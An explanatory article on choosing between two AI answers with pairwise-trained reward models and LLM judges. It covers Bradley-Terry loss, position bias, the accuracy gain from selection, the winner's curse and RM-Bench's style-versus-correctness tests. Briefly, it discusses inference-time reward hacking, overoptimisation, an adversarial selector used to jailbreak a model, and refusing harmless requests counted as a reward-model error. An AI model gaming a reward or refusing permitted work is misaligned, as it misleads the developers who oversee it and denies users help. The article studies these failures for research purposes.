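# Choosing the better of two AI answers with a reward model trained on pairwise preferences, and how the choice goes wrong

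## How does a reward model trained on pairs choose between two answers?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. Two runs on the same prompt therefore tend to produce different answers, and one may be right where the other is wrong. Best-of-two selection uses this variation by drawing two answers to one prompt, comparing them, and showing the user only the winner. With n answers, the procedure is called best-of-n sampling, or reranking.

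The selector is whatever compares the two answers, commonly a reward model. A reward model is a language model with an output layer that gives a prompt and answer a single score, meant to track how good the answer is. Developers build reward models mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that score highly. Choosing between finished answers uses the same scores but requires no further training of the model that wrote them.

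Suppose a user asks how many days February had in 1900. Answer A correctly gives 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Answer B gives 29, because 1900 is divisible by 4. The system runs the reward model once on the prompt with answer A, which scores 1.2, and once on the prompt with answer B, which scores 0.4. It shows the user answer A because that score is higher.

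Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual construction. The prompt and answer pass through the layers of a language model, which turn the text into a long list of numbers at every token. The list at the last token reflects the whole prompt and answer, and a final linear layer reduces it to a single score. The model scores each answer separately, so answer B has no effect on the score of answer A. The meaning of scores such as 1.2 and 0.4 depends on the training.

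### Collecting the pairs

The training data consist of comparisons, mostly made by people. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The workers picked the more helpful and honest reply and continued the conversation from it. They could also rate how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

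Later datasets add more checks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took the two answers to each prompt from different models in a pool of 17. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), or chose "Neither response is valid". The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, discarded the pair if these were still more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. It published the pairs that averaged to a tie but did not train the reward model on them. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) did train on ties, counting each as half a win for each answer.

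Even careful annotators disagree. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that their hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63%. Because no rule could match judgments that conflict, a model of such data has to predict how likely each preference is.

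### The Bradley-Terry probability and the loss

The standard model is older than computing with language. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a way to derive a ranking from pairwise comparisons, and *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) points to a similar model by Zermelo from 1929. Each contestant has a positive strength p, and contestant A beats contestant B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives

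P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference r_A − r_B is the margin. In the February example the margin is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator would prefer answer A. A margin of zero would give 50% and a margin of 2 about 88%. Readers who know chess ratings can multiply by 174, the conversion that the Anthropic researchers used: a margin of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 139 Elo points.

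*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains what the formula above assumes about annotators. Every answer is assumed to have a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and always picks the answer that looks better to them, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the formula follows. A normal distribution would give the slightly different curve that Thurstone proposed in 1927. The logistic version is preferred because it is convenient and fits data somewhat better, so the exact figure of 69% is partly a matter of convention.

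A sports team plays many matches, from which its strength can be estimated directly, while an answer typically appears in a single comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate strength for it. The reward model therefore has to compute the score from the text, which also lets it score answers that nobody has compared.

Maximum likelihood turns the probability into a training objective. The aim is to find the model weights under which the annotators' recorded choices come out as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns maximising into minimising. Each pair then contributes the Bradley-Terry loss:

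loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If annotators chose answer A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If they chose answer B, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, because the model assigned B a probability of only 31%.

A training step follows the slope of this loss downward. Raising the chosen answer's score or lowering the rejected answer's score reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − σ(margin). If A is the chosen answer, the rate is 0.31. If the two scores could move freely, a step of size 0.1 would raise A's score from 1.2 to 1.231 and lower B's from 0.4 to 0.369, increasing the predicted preference for A from 69.0% to 70.3%. If annotators had chosen B, the rate would be 0.69, and the correction would be more than twice as large and in the opposite direction. When the model already ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 4, the rate is only 0.018, so the scores barely change.

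The training step changes the weights that the model uses to score every answer, so the scores of other answers shift along with these two. This is the only way a comparison about February 1900 can affect the score of an answer about tax law.

The loss has no term for how much better the chosen answer was. For Llama 2, Meta added one by subtracting a larger amount from the score difference inside the sigmoid when annotators' preference was stronger, which pushed the model to score clear-cut pairs further apart. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvement had faded at larger scale.

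### Scores without a zero point

Add 5 to both scores in the example and they become 6.2 and 5.4. Subtract 10 and they become −8.8 and −9.6. The margin is still 0.8, the loss is still 0.37 and answer A still wins. The constant may even differ from one prompt to the next, because the loss only ever subtracts scores for the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where x is the prompt, y the answer and C(x) any amount that depends on the prompt alone. Then

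r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + C(x) − r(x, y₂) − C(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

and the two reward models fit any set of preference data equally well. More data does not help. As Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, observe, even infinitely many comparisons would not settle which of these models training returns.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) argues that pairwise data doesn't fix the scale of the scores either, only the order of the answers. This is true of orderings alone, but the Bradley-Terry model gets a scale by assuming the logistic curve, under which a 69% preference corresponds to a margin of 0.8. The scale matters little for choosing between answers because, as Sun and colleagues point out, any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same answer.

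The scores rank the two answers but do not show whether the winner is any good. If both answers had been wrong, with A giving 30 days and B 31, one would still have scored higher, and the system would have shown it to the user. A score of 1.2 or −8.8 does not by itself show whether an answer is acceptable. The data collection adds to the problem. Annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference could mark both answers in a pair as invalid, but Wang and colleagues removed every pair that even one annotator had marked this way. This is sensible for learning an order, but it discards the evidence that would reveal a bad pair.

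Researchers have set the level of the scores by convention in several ways. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's outputs so that human-written reference summaries scored zero on average, which sets one overall level but not a level for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine scores from several reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x), so they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. The penalty pulls the scores in every pair towards an average of zero, whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible, so it makes reward models comparable but does not make their scores a measure of quality.

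Giving the score a meaningful zero point requires asking annotators a different question. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an option to reject all the answers and fix its score at zero. An answer's score then equals the log-odds of an annotator choosing it over rejecting everything, so a positive score means that acceptance is more likely than rejection. They ran a small test in which a 270-million-parameter model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier stood in for the annotators. The score is still an estimate, and the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable continuations when given one for each of 1,000 prompts.

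### A chance of being preferred, not of being correct

The 69% in the example is the predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer A, which is correct regardless of what annotators think. If the reward model had given the score of 1.2 to answer B instead, it would have predicted a 69% preference for a wrong answer. That prediction could still be accurate if most annotators don't know the rule for century years. The two probabilities add up to 100% even when both answers are wrong.

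The margin between two replies' scores can be a good predictor of how likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one. Anthropic researchers sorted held-out pairs by margin and checked how often crowdworkers had picked the higher-scoring reply. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the share closely followed the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. Accuracy was lower when both replies scored highly, partly because two good replies tend to have similar scores.

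The same researchers did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. This can lead a reward model to favour a false answer by a large margin, as it did in one test pair. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other, which the model favoured, fluently but wrongly says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270). People wrote that reply for the test, while the training data contained only model-written text, so the case may overstate how often this happens.

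The gap between preference and correctness narrows if the labels are based on correctness. A developer can build training pairs from one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, as Lambert describes, and apply the same Bradley-Terry loss. A prediction of 69% for answer A then estimates the chance that A is correct, given that exactly one of the two answers is. It doesn't estimate the chance that a single answer, considered alone, is correct. To estimate that, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step that converts scores into probabilities, which requires answers already known to be correct or incorrect.

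### Selectors that take both answers at once

A pair-input preference model reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs a single number, p, that indicates which answer is better. This number replaces the margin, which is the difference between two separate scores, and the loss has the same form: −log σ(p(x, chosen, rejected)), where x is the prompt. Because the model doesn't score answers individually, there is no free constant that could be added to both scores without changing the margin.

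Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) give the main argument for this design in *LLM-Blender*. Answers from capable models often differ in a few important words, and a model that processes both answers together can attend to the difference directly. The design can also represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is impossible when each answer gets a single score. The drawback is that comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, though two answers need only one.

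An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate answers in text. It typically receives instructions, the user's question and both answers, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes discriminative from generative models by their output. Discriminative models, such as scalar reward models, end in a layer that produces a number, whereas generative ones use the language model's ability to predict text. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a scalar score takes little compute but doesn't explain why one answer won. A judge's written reasoning can take many times longer to produce than a score.

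In both designs, the choice can depend on which answer comes first. This cannot happen with a scalar reward model, which scores each answer separately. A model that takes both answers as one sequence also receives information about their positions, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that it will choose the same answer when the order is swapped. Training can reduce the effect. Jiang and colleagues shuffle the order within each pair, and Xu and colleagues include every pair in both orders with the label flipped, but neither method guarantees consistency on new pairs.

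Averaging does, at the cost of a second run. Let J(a, b) be the predicted probability that a is better than b when a comes first. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) defines the corrected value as

J̃(a, b) = ½ (J(a, b) + 1 − J(b, a))

Suppose the model gives answer A a 75% chance of being better when A comes first, and gives answer B a 55% chance when B comes first. In each order, the model favours the first answer. Averaged over both orders, A's chance is ½ (0.75 + 1 − 0.55) = 0.60 and B's is 0.40, so A wins regardless of the order. If the model instead gave 80% to whichever answer came first, both averages would be 50%, so averaging would remove the bias but leave no basis for choosing between the answers.

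That outcome is common with judges that return only a verdict. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined recorded runs of LLM selectors and found that order decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. For human annotators, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a difference of only 5.1% between the two positions. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on generated images, Qwen3.5-9B reversed its verdict on 54.7% of pairs when the order changed, although its accuracy was similar in both orders. The model is right in only one of the two orders on each reversed pair, so its average accuracy could not exceed about 73% even if it judged all the other pairs correctly. A best-of-two system with such a judge needs a rule for split verdicts, such as a coin toss or the margin of a scalar reward model.

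### Where systems use the choice

Ranking by learned scores predates chatbots. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to work on ordering search results, some of which learned from users' clicks, but they used the model mainly for reinforcement learning. A year later, Nakano and colleagues made selection central to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. It generated 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one with the highest reward score. People preferred the best of 64 to a single unselected answer 68% of the time. In 2022, the Anthropic researchers used a similar system, usually with 16 samples, to collect more comparisons from their crowdworkers. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues applied a pair-input model to answers from 11 language models.

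In all these cases, the reward model chooses while the user waits, and the model that writes the answers doesn't change. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mention a second use, for training, in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. A developer draws several answers to each of many prompts, keeps the highest-scoring ones, trains the language model to imitate them, and then repeats the process.

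A reward model's choices can also be used to create new preference pairs without new annotators. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses two common methods, which pair the highest-scoring of n answers with either a random one or the lowest-scoring one. When there are only two answers, both methods produce the same pair, with the higher-scoring answer labelled as preferred.

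## How much can choosing between two answers gain or lose?

Choosing between two answers affects whether the user gets a correct one only when the pair is mixed, meaning that exactly one answer is correct. If both are correct or both are wrong, the choice makes no difference to correctness. The benefit therefore depends on how often the model produces mixed pairs and on the selector's pair accuracy, which is the share of mixed pairs from which it picks the correct answer.

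### The gain on a single prompt

Let p be the probability that a single answer to a given prompt is correct, and a the pair accuracy on that prompt. Two independent draws are both correct with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². They form a mixed pair with probability 2p(1 − p), where the factor of 2 appears because either draw may be the correct one. The selected answer is correct whenever both are, and in a share a of the mixed pairs:

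P(selected answer is correct) = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

Subtracting p, the accuracy of a single draw, gives the change due to selection:

p² + 2p(1 − p)a − p = p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for models that score each answer, but uses the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead of pair accuracy. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a random positive example (here, a correct answer) scores higher than a random negative one. On a single prompt, AUROC equals pair accuracy if a coin toss settles ties. The formula also covers LLM judges and preference models that take both answers as input, because it depends only on how often the selector is right.

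Suppose each answer is independently correct with probability p = 0.6, and the selector picks the correct answer with probability a = 0.8 when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Of 100 pairs, on average 36 contain two correct answers, 48 contain one of each and 16 contain two wrong answers. The selector picks the correct answer in 38.4 of the 48 mixed pairs, so 74.4% of the selected answers are correct, compared with 60% for a single draw. If a is only 0.45, it picks the correct answer in 21.6 of the mixed pairs and accuracy falls to 57.6%, which is worse than showing the first answer without drawing a second. The break-even point is a = 0.5 for every value of p. A reward model can fall below it if it favours polished answers and the wrong answers are more polished.

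In 16 of the pairs both answers are wrong, so even a perfect selector would reach only 84%, a gain of 24 points. If p is the chance that a single answer to a prompt is right, the largest possible gain on that prompt is p(1 − p), which peaks at 25 points when p = 0.5. A selector's recovery is the share of this possible gain that it achieves. On a single prompt, recovery equals 2a − 1, where a is the pair accuracy, the share of mixed pairs in which the selector picks the right answer. A pair accuracy of 80% gives a recovery of only 60%, because random choice would already be right on half of the mixed pairs.

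Selection changes accuracy little in absolute terms when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because mixed pairs are then rare. With a = 0.8, the gain is 2.85 percentage points at both p = 0.95 and p = 0.05. This removes more than half of the errors at p = 0.95, where the error rate falls from 5% to 2.15%. At p = 0.05, the user still nearly always gets a wrong answer, because the error rate only falls from 95% to 92.15%.

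Some judges only accept or reject each answer. If a judge accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the system picks at random when the judge accepts both or neither, pair accuracy is ½ + ½(t − f) and recovery is t − f. A judge that rarely rejects correct answers can therefore still choose poorly if it also accepts many wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports acceptance rates for eight LLM judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. If those rates held on every problem, pair accuracy would be about 71% and recovery about 42%.

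If both answers are wrong, one option is to draw again. Dorner and colleagues compare best-of-n sampling with redrawing until an answer scores above a threshold. With a perfect verifier and a probability p = 0.6 that each answer is correct, redrawing takes 1.67 draws on average and always ends with a correct answer, whereas best-of-two takes 2 draws and reaches 84% accuracy. For imperfect scores, they prove that redrawing is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws, under a condition on the shape of the ROC curve. But redrawing needs a score threshold that separates acceptable from unacceptable answers, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide. It also takes an unpredictable number of draws, while best-of-two always takes two.

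### When prompts differ

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. A real system receives both easy and hard prompts, so inserting the average p and a can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.9 and a = 0.9, and the other half have p = 0.3 and a = 0.4.

| | Easy half | Hard half | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single draw | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Share of mixed pairs | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
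| Pair accuracy on these prompts | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 of all mixed pairs |
| Accuracy after selection | 0.972 | 0.258 | 0.615 |
| Change | +0.072 | −0.042 | +0.015 |

The mean gain is 1.5 points. This is the mean of p(1 − p), which is 0.15, multiplied by 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. The 0.55 is the pair accuracy when every mixed pair counts once, as it arises when the system draws two answers to each prompt. Averaging pair accuracy over prompts instead gives 0.65 and a gain of 0.15 × (2 × 0.65 − 1) = 0.045, or 4.5 points. That is three times too high because it gives both halves equal weight, although the hard half supplies 70% of the mixed pairs.

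Averaging p as well makes the estimate worse. A uniform p of 0.6 would make 48% of pairs mixed, but in this example only 30% are, because a model that is usually right on some prompts and usually wrong on others rarely gives one right and one wrong answer to the same prompt. With a = 0.65, the estimated gain would be 7.2 points. Iyengar gives a real example with ten draws. The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

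Selectors tend to get worse as problems get harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) sorted problems by difficulty and found that LLM verifiers recognised fewer correct answers on the harder ones, with no consistent trend in how well they spotted wrong answers. One cause is that verifiers work out their own reference answer to compare against, and that answer can be wrong. In the hard set, this happened in 39.1% of the cases where a verifier rejected a correct answer. In the notation above, t falls while f stays roughly the same, which moves pair accuracy towards one half. Pair accuracy would fall below one half, as it does in the hard half of the example, only if the verifier accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The example is therefore harsher than this evidence alone supports.

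The error also appears in forecasts for real systems. Iyengar studied a system that answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset. It drew several answers to each question, had LLM judges accept or reject each one, and submitted one of the accepted answers at random. Using a majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 answers and by 4.8 points with 64. A forecast based on acceptance rates averaged across all questions predicted gains of 3.7 and 10.0 points, while one that used each question's own rates predicted 1.2 and 4.6.

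Another mistake is to compare correct answers to some prompts with wrong answers to others. A reward model may give high scores to all answers on easy prompts, which makes it look good at separating correct from wrong answers but does not help it choose between two answers to the same prompt. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 across all issues but 0.75 within issues. The lower figure is the one that applies to best-of-two selection, and using it reduces the implied recovery from 58% to 50%.

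### When answers are better or worse by degrees

Many answers, such as summaries or essays, can be better or worse without being simply correct or wrong. A common simplification is to assume that the reward model's score and the true quality follow a bivariate normal distribution across the possible answers to a prompt. Each then has a bell-shaped distribution, and a correlation ρ describes how closely the two are related.

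Two draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average. The higher one is half that distance above the mean, so selection raises the expected score by 0.564 standard deviations. If an answer's score is one standard deviation above the mean, its quality is on average ρ standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in quality is 0.564ρ standard deviations. If essays on a given topic vary with a standard deviation of 10 marks and ρ = 0.5, best-of-two selection adds 2.8 marks on average, compared with 5.6 for perfect selection. If ρ is negative, selection lowers quality on average.

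In this model, pair accuracy is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is two thirds when ρ = 0.5. If answers were either correct or wrong, a pair accuracy of two thirds would recover one third of the possible gain. Here it recovers half, because the selector makes most of its mistakes on pairs of similar quality, where picking the worse answer loses little quality. A reward model that makes its mistakes on pairs with large differences in quality would do much worse at the same pair accuracy.

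The gap between the rise in score and the rise in quality is an instance of the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an auction in which every bidder estimates what an item is worth. The highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated the value, so the winner pays too much. Likewise, an answer can win because it is good or because the reward model overrated it, and its score reflects both its quality and the model's error.

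Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent random error that averages zero, and quality and error each have a variance of 1. A single answer's score is then correct on average. The selected answer's score is about 0.80 above the mean, but its quality is only 0.40 above, and the other 0.40 is error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general rule for the best-measured of K candidates. If a share h² of the variance in the measurements comes from real differences, the true gain is h² times the measured gain. The paper equates this overstatement with the "optimizer's curse", which Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

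Overstatement alone does not make selection harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also models the score as true quality plus independent noise, and points out that if this noise were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. In some of its experiments, quality eventually fell, so there must also have been another kind of error. In a best-of-two system with purely random errors, the winning score is a biased estimate of the winning answer's quality, so a developer who wants to know the real improvement has to measure it separately.

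The bias grows if a system also requires the winner to pass a test based on the same measurement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a proposed change with a true effect of −1 and measurement error with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements average about +0.53 while the true effect is still −1, so the developer would have done better to reject every proposal.

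There is a similar gap in how often the selected answer beats a new one. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the best of n answers beats a new answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, even when the same reward model picks the answer and judges the comparison. For best-of-two, the maximum is two thirds, because each of the three answers is equally likely to score highest and the selected answer is the better of two of them. With 64 answers the maximum is 98%, far above the 68% that WebGPT reached with human judges. Inconsistent human judgments and errors in the reward model both contribute to that difference, in unknown proportions.

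### The limits of the harm

A selector can only choose between the two answers the model drew, which limits the damage that even a very bad selector can do. Suppose a single draw produces some type of answer, such as one with an invented citation, with probability b. A selector that rejects this type whenever possible shows it only if both answers are of that type, which happens with probability b². A selector that picks this type whenever possible shows it if at least one answer is of that type, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − b)² = 2b − b². Every other selector shows it with a probability between these two.

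If 1% of answers contain an invented citation, selection can therefore move the rate to anywhere between 0.01% and 1.99%. Because 2b − b² is less than 2b, selection can at most double the probability of any outcome. This limit holds for each prompt, and so for the average over prompts, even if an attacker designed the selector. Beirami and colleagues warn that best-of-n with an adversarial reward can effectively jailbreak a model, or get around its safety training. With two draws, however, a harmful answer that appears once in a million attempts would still appear less than twice in a million.

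The same limit applies to errors, so a model that is wrong 10% of the time will be wrong at most 19% of the time after selection. Selection can change the rate of rare correct answers by a much larger factor. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the worst possible selector reduces this to 1%, since it picks a correct answer only when both draws are correct.

Beirami and colleagues derive exactly how selection changes each answer's probability, assuming a scalar reward model that never gives two different answers the same score. Choosing the better of two draws multiplies an answer's probability by F + F⁻, where F is the share of draws that score no higher than that answer and F⁻ is the share that score strictly lower. When each individual answer is very improbable, as long texts usually are, F and F⁻ are almost equal, so the multiplier is about twice the answer's percentile expressed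 as a fraction. An answer with a median score stays about as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile becomes about 1.8 times as likely, and the lowest-scoring answers almost disappear.

Researchers often condense such changes into one number, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers that the new procedure produces, of log(new probability / old probability), and it is zero if nothing has changed. With a multiplier of 2u for an answer at percentile u (written as a number from 0 to 1), the divergence is

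∫₀¹ 2u log(2u) du = log 2 − ½ ≈ 0.19 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The general expression for n draws is log n − (n − 1)/n. Several earlier papers, including the one by Stiennon and colleagues, treated it as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound. The true figure is lower if the model often gives the same answer twice, because there is then nothing to choose between. For a model with only two possible outputs, each equally likely, it is 0.13 nats for best-of-two.

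The doubling limit also appears in the bounds that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives for Rényi divergences, a family of measures that put more weight on the largest increases in probability as their order rises. As the order goes to infinity, the bound for two draws approaches log 2, which corresponds to a doubling.

Beirami and colleagues value a small KL divergence because it implies that the selected answers largely preserve the original model's capabilities. But it is weak evidence that selection is harmless, because KL divergence measures how much selection changes the distribution of answers, not whether the answers improve. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one of them correct, and the selector always prefers the wrong one, accuracy falls from 50% to 25%. This is the largest drop that best-of-two can cause, yet the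 KL divergence is only 0.13 nats. A perfect selector would raise accuracy to 75% with the same divergence.

### The best possible selector

At the other extreme, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that no reward model can do better in best-of-n selection than one that puts every pair of answers in the right order. Its highest-scoring candidate is always the best one, so no selector can return anything better. This holds for any number of draws, whatever the size of the margins.

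Margins do matter when the scores are used to train a model through reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce. To test this, they took the reward model that served as the true standard in their experiments and shrank the differences between its scores without changing their order, so it would still pick the better of two answers by that standard. Training the small language model Pythia-2.8B with these scores improved it more slowly than training with reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly.

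The proposition applies only to perfect accuracy, so it can't be used to rank imperfect reward models. Suppose the two answers differ by 1 mark in 90% of pairs and by 20 marks in the other 10%. A reward model that is right on all the small differences and wrong on all the large ones has a pair accuracy of 90%, but loses an average of 2 marks per pair compared with perfect selection. One that is right on all the large differences and wrong on a third of the small ones has a pair accuracy of 70%, but loses an average of 0.3 marks per pair.

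Pair accuracy also depends on whose answers the selector has to compare. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on existing answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and another only on answers from Pythia-2.8B. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly but only 58.7% of Pythia's. The model trained on Pythia's answers was less accurate on UltraFeedback's pairs, at 63.0%, but more accurate on Pythia's, at 66.0%.

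## Does the reward model prefer style to substance?

The two answers in a mixed pair rarely differ only in correctness. One may also be longer, contain more bullet points or sound more certain. Each of these is a style cue, a feature of presentation that can change without affecting correctness. If a reward model gives a higher score for a style cue, its choice depends partly on which answer has that cue.

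*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows this with three answers to a question about the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gives 4.48 to a correct answer, which explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Ending the wrong answer with a remark about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is raises its score to 4.66.

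The error costs 0.01, and seven words that add no information are worth 0.19. Suppose the remark would also add 0.19 to the correct answer, for a score of 4.67. A mixed pair can then take four forms, with these margins in favour of the correct answer:

| | Wrong answer without the remark (4.47) | Wrong answer with the remark (4.66) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer without the remark (4.48) | +0.01 | −0.18 |
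| Correct answer with the remark (4.67) | +0.20 | +0.01 |

Pair accuracy is 75% if all four forms are equally common, but 0% if the correct answers are always the short ones and the wrong answers always have the remark. A developer who tests only pairs with matching styles would measure 100% and miss the problem, because the tiny score margin for correctness decides those pairs.

### How RM-Bench crosses style with correctness

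RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, does the same with three styles and 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has a correct answer and a wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most answers of both kinds, so the reward model usually can't pick the correct answer by detecting which one a stronger model wrote.

The wrong answers come from different sources. For each of 529 maths and 228 coding problems, Liu, Yao and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. A best-of-two system has to choose between mixed pairs like these. For 129 factual chat prompts, they had GPT-4o insert errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For the remaining 441 prompts, which concern safety, the wrong answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. An uncensored Llama model wrote the answers that comply with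 harmful requests. A refusal is easy to tell from a reply that complies, and reward models score much higher on safety than on maths or code.

GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and lists. Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to get a detailed plain version, and then summarise that version to get a concise one. Three correct and three wrong versions give nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

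| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy split the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Hard split the wrong answer does, and in the Normal split the styles match. A reward model that scored only elaborateness would get 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal. One that scored only correctness would get the same accuracy on all three.

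High accuracy on the Hard split isn't enough to show that a reward model prefers substance to style, because a bias towards plain answers also produces it. Among the 20 reward models with the best averages in the original tests, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest Hard accuracy, at 69.4%, but it reached only 57.5% on Easy, and 13 of the other 19 beat it on Normal. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for existing debiasing methods, which consistently raised Hard accuracy and lowered Easy accuracy.

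The styles also differ much more in some domains than in others. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 423 with Markdown, while correct code answers go only from 503 to 664. The Normal split doesn't match length exactly either. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones, so a bias towards length lowers accuracy there too.

### Hard accuracy since 2024

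Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best on average, Skywork AI's Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Random guessing would score 50%, and 13 of the top 20 models fell below that on Hard. Size helped little. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward has more than 40 times as many parameters as the Skywork model and scored 56.1% on Hard.

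The Skywork model did worst in maths and code, where correctness is easiest to define, with Hard accuracies of 28.4% and 30.7%. Suppose a language model solves a maths problem 60% of the time and its correct solutions are always plainer than its wrong ones. With a pair accuracy of 28.4%, best-of-two selection would lower its accuracy from 60% to about 50% (0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 × (2 × 0.284 − 1)).

Scoring correctness separately from verbosity did not solve the problem for Nemotron-340B-Reward. Its correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones in the safety domain, but in maths and code the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

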